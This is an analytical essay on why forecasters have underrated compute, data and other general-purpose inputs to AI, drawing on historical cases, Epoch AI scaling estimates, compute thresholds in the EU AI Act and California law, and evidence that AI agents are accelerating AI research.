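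Experiments suggest that when several causes are all necessary for an outcome, people pick the abnormal one. In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser described an office where administrative assistants may take pens from the receptionist's desk but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and the receptionist then has no pen when she needs it. People mostly agreed that the professor caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant did, although both had taken a pen. Researchers disagree about how much of the effect comes from blame.

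If people treat inputs the same way, we would expect them to give compute little credit when everyone has the same computers and a lot when one team has far more. The reaction to Deep Blue fits this pattern, because people talked about its brute force and many overlooked its chess knowledge. The low prestige of collecting images compared with building models fits it too.

These are only examples, and no experiment seems to have tested whether people give compute or data too little credit for an AI result. A simple experiment would show people two systems that differ in both method and compute, tell them how much each difference affected the score, and ask them to divide the credit. For a real case, Ho and colleagues' division of the gains in language modeling could serve as a rough standard. But nobody has asked AI researchers for their estimates and compared them with that division, so it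 isn't clear whether researchers are wrong, or in which direction.

### What researchers are rewarded for

Researchers build careers on results that other people can attribute to them. A researcher who invents a method can publish it, name it and teach it to students. A larger computer does less to distinguish one researcher from another, even when it improves the results more than the method does, because a department buys it and a rival with the same budget can buy one too.

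Reviewers have sometimes reinforced this preference, as IBM's translation group found in 1988, and Hans Moravec complained of similar snobbery in the 1970s. Rewarding ideas can also be reasonable, because if a program improves only by running ten times as long, a reader may learn very little about why it works. John Pierce made a similar complaint about speech recognition.

Short projects also encourage researchers to underrate compute. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of computing a dollar buys in AI chips grows 1.49-fold a year, which compounds to 3.3-fold over a three-year grant and about 54-fold over ten years. A graduate student who has to finish in three years may be right to spend that time making a program five times as efficient, even though the work can lose most of its value within ten years.

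Researchers can neglect an input without being wrong about it. A student who expects compute to overtake clever methods in ten years may still work on clever methods. To show that rewards changed people's beliefs, someone would have to compare the predictions of researchers in different positions, and no one has done this in any of the cases.

Rewards also changed once scale began to produce impressive results. The 2020 paper on scaling laws presented findings about compute and data as a scientific result credited to named researchers, so others could build a reputation by studying scale. AI companies also pay people very well to run large training runs. If rewards were the main cause of underrating, the error should have mostly disappeared among these people. Todd's finding that company leaders were slightly too optimistic about AI progress is consistent with this.

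Sellers have the opposite incentive, but that doesn't settle whether their claims are true. Francis Crocker, who sold electric motors, was largely right, while UUNET, which sold internet connections, was badly wrong. The opposing incentives do help explain why the same input can have critics who expect too little of it and promoters who expect too much.

### Why makers of an input may invest too little

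Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that an ordinary market will produce "too little, too late" innovation in a general-purpose technology and in the industries that use it. The technology's maker pays for an improvement but captures only part of its value. The industries that use the technology must also invest before they benefit, and they share the benefit with the maker through the price they pay.

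Suppose a chipmaker can develop a better chip for $120 million. Four industries would each gain $50 million from using it, but each would first have to spend $15 million on new software. The total gain is $200 million and the total cost is $180 million, so the chip is worth making. But if the chip's price splits the gains evenly between the chipmaker and the industries, the chipmaker gets $100 million and loses $20 million. It therefore doesn't make the chip, and the industries don't write the software.

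The companies could solve this by agreeing in advance that the chipmaker gets 65% of the gains. It would then earn $130 million on its $120 million, and each industry would keep $17.5 million on its $15 million. Such agreements are hard to make when the buyers are in many industries and some of them don't exist yet. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's result applies to arm's-length trade, in which companies simply buy and sell at a price. Even with a good agreement, each side would tend to stop improving its product too early, because it would pay for each additional improvement but get only part of the return.

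The industries also affect each other. When banks buy more chips, the chipmaker has more reason to improve them, which helps hospitals. The banks don't count this benefit when they decide how many to buy. The chipmaker and its customers also have to guess what the other will do. If software companies expect chips to improve slowly, they won't write programs that need fast ones, and the chipmaker then sees little demand for fast chips. A forecast that is too low can therefore help cause the slow progress it predicted, and the people who made it may never learn that more was possible.

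The argument explains low investment much better than it explains low forecasts. The chipmaker in the example knows exactly what the chip is worth and still doesn't make it. Too little investment in an input therefore doesn't show that investors underrate it.

The problem also may not apply to AI chips in 2026. Chipmakers already capture a large share of the value, which is Jim Covello's complaint. Cloud companies have signed huge long-term agreements with suppliers and customers, which is one way to avoid arm's-length trade. They also fear falling behind each other, which can lead a whole industry to overinvest, as it did with fiber in the 1990s. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg identified a real reason for underinvestment, but competition can outweigh it.

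### The Edinburgh supercomputer

Governments can pay for a general-purpose input when companies would invest too little, but they have their own reasons to postpone the spending. Britain's Conservative government promised £800 million for an exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, able to perform 10¹⁸ operations a second. Labour won the election in July 2024 and shelved the project within weeks. The BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reported that the new government also dropped £500 million for the AI Research Resource, which funds computing power for AI.

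The government said it cancelled the Edinburgh supercomputer because the project had never been funded. In ITPro's *£1.3 billion in funding for AI and tech projects scrapped by government*, a spokesperson said ministers faced "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments" and had to restore economic stability. Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reports that Peter Kyle, the science secretary, told a parliamentary committee in November that the project "did not exist in the first place" because the Conservatives hadn't allocated any funds to it. The university had trusted the promise enough to build a £31 million facility for the machine, according to Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation ‘is science’s HS2 moment’* (2024).

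In June 2025 the same government restored the project and promised it up to £750 million in a multi-year spending review. Ministers said the computer would help researchers in fields such as medicine and climate science. In January they had already accepted a plan to expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030.

The cancellation is weak evidence that politicians underrate compute, even though the benefits would have gone to researchers and patients who didn't yet know they would need it. The government kept another £300 million for the AI Research Resource because that funding was already in place, according to The Herald. That summer it also canceled roads and a tunnel near Stonehenge and took winter fuel payments away from most pensioners, all of which were far more visible to voters than a supercomputer. The decisions seem to have depended mainly on whether money was available.

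Kyle had a political reason to blame his predecessors, and a government that valued the machine more could have found the money by cutting something else. When the government restored the project ten months later, ministers may have changed their minds about compute, or they may have valued it all along and waited for a proper budget.

The delay was also less harmful than it might seem. If the price of this kind of computing fell at the rate Epoch AI gives for AI chips, a pound bought about 40% more of it after ten months. But researchers lost the work they could have done in the meantime, and the university had an empty building. A finance minister who knows that computers will keep getting cheaper also has an equally good argument for waiting every year.

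### Explanations that need no bias

Many of the low forecasts may have been reasonable when people made them. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 thought compute was equally likely to keep growing fivefold a year or to slow to 1.4-fold. After three years it would have grown 125-fold or 2.7-fold. A forecast halfway between them on a logarithmic scale is about 18.5-fold, which is wrong by a factor of nearly seven in either case. Because the fast growth continued, the forecast now looks far too low, even though the forecaster was not biased.

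This defense works well for Todd and for the analysts' forecast at the start of 2024. It is weaker for the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, whose median forecast for 2024 was already below what GPT-4 had probably cost, and weakest for the analysts in 2025, who had just seen the same forecast fail.

A low production plan can also come from an accurate view of demand, if an unsold machine would lose the company more money than a missed order. That could easily have been true of IBM's 650. If an unsold machine costs three times as much as a missed sale, the company does best by building a number that it thinks demand has a 75% chance of exceeding. But IBM sold about 40 times as many 650s as it expected, and caution alone could explain that only if its range of forecasts was extremely wide.

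Analysts have some career reasons to be cautious. In 2000 the economists Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found that inexperienced analysts were more likely to lose their jobs after bold earnings forecasts, even when their forecasts were as accurate as others'. These analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. The risk of losing their jobs can explain why analysts update slowly when the consensus is too low, but it would slow them just as much if the consensus were too high. It also doesn't explain the results of the tournament, where the organizers rewarded participants for accuracy.

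The most famous misses could also be noise. Suppose 1,000 forecasters are right on average but typically miss by a factor of three either way. If their errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, one or two forecasts will be more than 27 times too low. About as many will be 27 times too high, but people don't quote those unless the input is famous for failing. A single large miss like IBM's is therefore weak evidence for any cause. Noise is a much worse explanation when a group's median is far off, because individual errors tend to cancel in a median.

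### Why a bias against growth is not enough

A general tendency to expect too little growth can't explain why people overestimated internet traffic, carbon capture and hydrogen, or why Moravec expected cheap computing so early. It also can't explain the errors behind the Fifth Generation project and Google Flu Trends, which were mostly about what the input could achieve.

Trouble with compounding might even lead people to overrate an input. Levy and Tasoff retell the legend of a king who agreed to pay for the invention of chess with a grain of rice on the first square, twice as much on the next, and so on. He accepted quickly because he didn't see that the total would exceed his kingdom's entire store. People who heard that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days may likewise have believed it because they didn't multiply it out. If so, the bias makes people expect too little when they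 extend past numbers themselves, but lets them accept too much when someone gives them a growth rate. Nobody has tested this with forecasts of general-purpose inputs.

### Causes compared across the cases

In the table, "direct" means a statement, forecast or decision by the people involved shows the cause at work. "Conjecture" means the cause fits what happened but no such evidence confirms it. A dash means there is little sign of the cause. The last row is a case of overrating.

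| Case | Trouble with compounding | Input held fixed | Only known uses counted | Growth expected to slow | Visible step credited | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, 1940s and 1950s | – | Conjecture | Direct | – | – | Conjecture |
| Electric power in factories | – | – | Direct | – | – | Conjecture |
| Computing power for AI, 1976 to 1997 | – | Conjecture | – | – | – | Conjecture |
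| Data for speech, translation and images | – | Direct | – | – | Conjecture | Direct |
| Training costs, forecast in 2022 | Conjecture | Direct | Direct | Direct | – | – |
| Investors and AI spending, 2024 to 2026 | Conjecture | – | Direct | Direct | – | Conjecture |
| Fiber-optic networks | Conjecture | – | – | Opposite | – | Conjecture |

Of the causes in the table, trouble with compounding has the best experimental evidence, but there is no direct evidence for it in the cases. There is direct evidence that observers counted only known uses in four of the six cases of underrating, which come from very different periods. This makes counting only known uses the most promising general explanation, although the evidence about investors comes mainly from what people said after DeepSeek's success and does little to explain why analysts' spending forecasts were low.

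The cases also differ in what people got wrong. Observers of early computers and electric motors mostly overlooked new uses and new ways of working. Critics of statistical translation underestimated how much text and computing power would become available, and their profession rewarded them for preferring theory. The forecasters of 2022 and the analysts of 2025 could see a growth trend but expected it to slow too soon. The fiber companies also saw a growth trend, and they lost money because they expected it to continue.

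## How AI strategists can guard against the error

Five practices would probably have caught many of the errors in these cases. Nobody has tested them on forecasts of general-purpose inputs, so the evidence for them comes mostly from psychology experiments and from forecasting in other fields.

### Forecast quantity and yield separately

Cotra's biological-anchors forecast was easy to correct because she gave separate growth rates for spending, chip prices and methods. When better data appeared, others could replace one number and keep the rest.

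The growth rates matter enormously over long periods. Suppose a goal requires a trillion times (twelve orders of magnitude) more effective compute than developers have. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, the wait is

12 ÷ log₁₀(g) years

If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra estimated, a trillionfold increase takes about 22 years. At the 10.7-fold annual growth in Epoch AI's data, it takes about 12. Correcting only Cotra's figure for annual growth in physical compute, from 2.8 to 3.6, shortens the wait to about 18 years. Correcting only her figure for annual improvement in methods, from 1.3 to 3.0, shortens it to about 13. A planner with the resources for one more study should therefore examine how fast methods are improving.

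The amount of compute a goal requires affects the wait less than one might expect. If the goal turns out to need 100 times more, the wait grows by 3.6 years at the slower rate and by less than two years at the faster one.

Ranges are better than single numbers. If physical compute grows threefold to fivefold a year and methods contribute 1.3-fold to threefold, the wait is between 10 and 20 years. The extremes of that range are more likely than they look, because many improvements in methods only help in large training runs, so the two rates tend to be high or low together.

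In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people. Estimating the parts of a quantity separately and multiplying them improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain, but often reduced it otherwise. Compute for AI training is both extreme and uncertain, so it is a good candidate for this method.

### Ask for the limit, its date and its size

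A planner can avoid expecting a slowdown too soon by starting from the trend and requiring anyone who predicts a halt to name the limit, say when it will matter and estimate how much growth it allows. Ryan Carey gave these details in his 2018 note, so readers could later see where his argument stopped applying.

Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* is a good example to follow. Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year, which would bring the largest training run to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, or 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. It estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow.

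| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The delay comes from steps that chips can't perform at the same time. A model has to finish processing one batch of text before it can start on the next, and beyond a certain size, bigger batches stop helping much.

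The power calculation shows how easily someone could exaggerate a limit. Meta trained Llama 3.1 in 2024 on chips that needed 27 megawatts. A run 5,000 times larger would seem to need 135 gigawatts, more than a quarter of average American power output. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a less precise number format to halve the power needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the requirement 24-fold, to about 6 gigawatts. That is still more than almost any single site could supply, so Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit, followed by chips.

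By late 2026 neither had stopped the growth. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and Epoch AI finds that the compute for leading models has grown about 10,000-fold since then, which implies roughly 3 × 10²⁷ today. Reaching the 2030 figure would require roughly another 65-fold increase, which would take about two and a half years at fivefold annual growth or about three at fourfold. This is only a rough check, partly because developers have published little about their largest models since early 2025.

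The power estimate looks too cautious so far. Epoch AI assumed that the best-supplied company might have about 10 of America's 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2030. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. The 2027 figure is OpenAI's own plan and covers serving customers as well as training. A later paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

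The supply of chips also looks adequate. The central estimate in 2024 was that one developer could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time, for a single run in 2030. Companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million in total by the end of 2025. If that total only doubled every year, it would reach 640 million by the end of 2030, and a developer with a sixth of it would have enough.

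### Three limits with dates

Other limits could still slow compute within a few years. One concerns how long a training run can last. A developer who starts earlier gets more computing time but has to use older chips and methods, and at some point a rival who starts later will finish with a better model. If methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, a run of T years that ends on a fixed date is worth

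T × (3 × 1.35)^(−T)

in effective compute. This is greatest when T = 1/ln(4.05), about 0.71 years or 8.6 months. Training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, compute growth of fivefold a year would then fall to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips. The limit also gets tighter when research goes well, because at tenfold yearly progress in methods the best length is under five months.

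The leading companies' share of the world's chips also limits how long they can keep buying compute faster than the industry as a whole, as OpenAI and Anthropic have been doing. The two probably held 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. They would hold about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only about as fast as world supply. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, around 8% of current world GDP. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had sped up economic growth dramatically.

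Building time could matter too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that very large data centers typically take one to three years to build. Suppose a developer waits to see the results from one cluster before ordering another ten times as large. If each takes a year, compute grows tenfold a year, but if each takes two years, it grows only about 3.2-fold. Such schedules can change quickly. In that essay Epoch AI listed Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, for late 2029 or 2030. It now expects Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice as many as the largest data center of 2026. (The two dates may refer to different stages of construction.)

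*Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast posted online, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that progress like that of the past six years would take 20 to 25 years. Because the forecast gives a date and a size for the slowdown, everyone will be able to see if it is wrong.

Strategists also have to decide which trend to start from. A reasonable method, used in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), is to fit several curves to the older data and see which best predicts the data left out of the fit. In that paper, three of four measures of AI capability showed strong evidence of acceleration. A strategist who averages an old trend and a new one could use this test to decide how much weight to give each.

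### Give doubling times and multiply them out

Growth in compute is hard to picture, and the way it is described affects how well people grasp it. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, found that people underestimated growth less when they saw doubling times instead of percentages. People did better still when asked how much time a measure against the disease would gain, and their median answer was correct.

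The same methods are easy to apply to compute, which has recently doubled every 5.2 months. A gigawatt data center takes about 2.1 years to build. At the recent rate, compute doubles nearly five times in that period, so the largest training run will be about 29 times bigger when the data center opens than when the company ordered it. A new method that cuts the compute for a training run to a third equals about eight months of growth.

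*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers and co-authors, 2020) is the best-known study of correcting these misperceptions. In late March 2020, the researchers instructed some American volunteers to avoid the common mistake of treating the growth as linear. This simple instruction led them to perceive faster growth and support social distancing more than people who did not receive it. But the volunteers were members of the public, and AI forecasters who already use logarithmic charts may have much less to gain.

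Expressing growth as a doubling time doesn't protect a planner from a false rate, such as UUNET's claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. Planners should project any such claim over several years, as Odlyzko did, and ask who would use that much.

### Record forecasts and the direction of their errors

An investor who had recorded analysts' forecasts of cloud companies' spending would have noticed by the second year that they were too low.

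The record should include forecasting errors in both directions, expressed as ratios. The superforecasters' median for the cost of the largest training run in 2024 was about 4.2 times too low, while Cotra's figure for 2025 was almost three times too high. On a logarithmic scale, these errors average to a forecast about 1.2 times too low, which is no reason to adjust the next forecast. A larger correction makes sense only if the errors are consistently in the same direction, preferably across more than one boom.

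There is some evidence that training and scored practice improve forecasts in general. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers four years of forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored. Less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6% to 11%, and people who practiced more also did better. But the questions were mostly about politics over a few months. Someone who forecasts compute five years ahead gets very little feedback, so it helps to add a forecast for next year, which can be scored sooner.

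### Find someone who believes the input is overrated

Fiber companies in the 1990s needed someone to argue that they were building too much. In a meta-analysis, Schwenk (1990) found that groups made better decisions when someone had the job of criticizing the plan than when they took an expert's advice. But in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that people who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than people playing devil's advocate.

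It is better to invite a real skeptic than to ask a believer to play one. Jim Covello would be a good choice on AI spending, since he was right about who would earn money first and has said what would change his mind.

Everyone should write down a forecast before the debate and save it. The 2022 tournament saved these forecasts, which is the only reason anyone knows that discussion made the experts' forecasts of training costs worse.

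### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers already rely on judgments about how much compute matters. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

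Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, criticized rules based on compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data and methods let small new models outperform much larger old ones. Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it use more compute to answer. She recommended thresholds that change over time, combined with other measures of risk.

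Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They see a threshold as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Compute suits this because a developer can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Regulators should then test those models before deciding what to require of the developer.

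Both sides therefore agree that compute alone can't measure danger. They disagree mostly about how many dangerous models the filter will miss, which depends on yield. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train now will take less than 4 × 10²³ in three years, far below the European threshold. Meanwhile, a threshold that catches only the largest run today will, in two years, catch runs one twenty-fifth the size of the largest run at that time. A fixed threshold can thus become too loose for efficient models and too strict for models well behind the frontier. The European Commission can change its threshold and designate models below it, which partly answers Hooker's objection.

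People who discuss compute thresholds also often count only the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs made up about 10% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its rival MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. A company that learns from others what works can skip some of this spending, so it could build a similar model for much less. A threshold based on the final run doesn't count the leader's experiments or reflect how much a follower saves by skipping them.

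### AI research labor as a new input

AI companies now use AI agents for some of their research. This labor is a general-purpose input because it can improve chips, data, training methods and anything else a company studies. Customers never see it, and people could easily underrate or overrate it, so the five practices are worth trying here.

The amount of work AI agents do is growing fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organization logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work. As recently as June 2026, agents did less work than people by this measure.

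Yield is much less even across tasks. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), covers inputs, process and outputs separately, which is the right way to start. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarizes the report's main results. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex code for running models. Multiplying agent-workdays by a success rate doesn't measure yield, because the finished tasks differ in value.

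Output measures can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of the independent evaluator METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, but calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher there can do. His colleagues disagree about some of his assumptions. Surveys may exaggerate too. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI had made their work twice as valuable, but METR's staff, who knew how often people overestimate this, gave the lowest answers of any group.

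The best public evidence about overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

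Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if overall progress has doubled in speed, progress in methods must have sped up by a factor of perhaps two to three. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor has to grow by the square of that, a factor of four to nine. She raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She calls the figure very uncertain.

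Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, divides the credit differently. He uses the formula

progress in methods ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labor if experiment compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if the company doubles its experiment compute too. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, and he puts AI labor's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but experiment compute is a different quantity. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. If Tadepalli is right, people are again giving compute too little credit, and a law that covers only final training runs misses the compute that matters most here.

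The second practice requires skeptics to name what would stop the acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. Experiment compute is the most plausible candidate, but how much it would limit progress depends on how well labor can substitute for it. Under Tadepalli's formula, 100 times the labor with no additional compute still speeds up progress almost 13-fold. But if every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, adding labor soon stops speeding up progress. Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and anyone who accepts or rejects it should say which of these assumptions they make.

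Strategists can make the pace clearer by stating it as time gained. If Anthropic is moving twice as fast, it now makes in six months the progress that used to take a year. A safety team that needs a year to test a new kind of model will face two years' worth of change, at the old pace, by the time it finishes.

The forecasting record is short and hard to score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Both forecasts look too low against METR's central estimate of two times, though Greenblatt's falls within METR's full range. METR also reviewed two of Anthropic's own risk reports, and if METR is right, Anthropic made the same kind of error in both. In May, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's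 argument overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

A skeptic could make a good case that people now overrate AI research labor. Most of the evidence comes from one company and from tasks with clear answers, and agents still fail at important engineering work. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some experts at a 2025 workshop considered AI's role in research an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The skeptic should also say what would settle the question, such as whether progress at other companies speeds up by November 2027. That will take careful measurement, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model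 capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI's research abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### The costs of overcorrecting

A planner who has learned that people underrate compute may start to treat every doubt about it as a bias. This can be very expensive. If a company builds for fivefold annual growth in demand and demand grows only 2.5-fold a year, after two years it will have four times the capacity it needs, and the unused chips will be losing value. Governments can make similar mistakes by buying computers without paying for the staff and data that make them useful, or by regulating large models while small ones cause the harm.

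Raising every forecast to allow for past errors also loses information. Suppose a forecaster quadruples an estimate because the last one was four times too low. Others who don't know about the adjustment may quadruple the estimate again, giving a figure 16 times the original.

It is safer to keep the forecast unbiased and apply caution when making the decision. Suppose being unprepared for fast progress would be nine times as bad as preparing for progress that never comes. The planner should then prepare for a pace that has only a 10% chance of being exceeded, even while expecting something slower. A company deciding whether to borrow money for a data center may lose more by overestimating demand than by underestimating it, in which case it should use the same forecast but prepare for a much lower level of demand.
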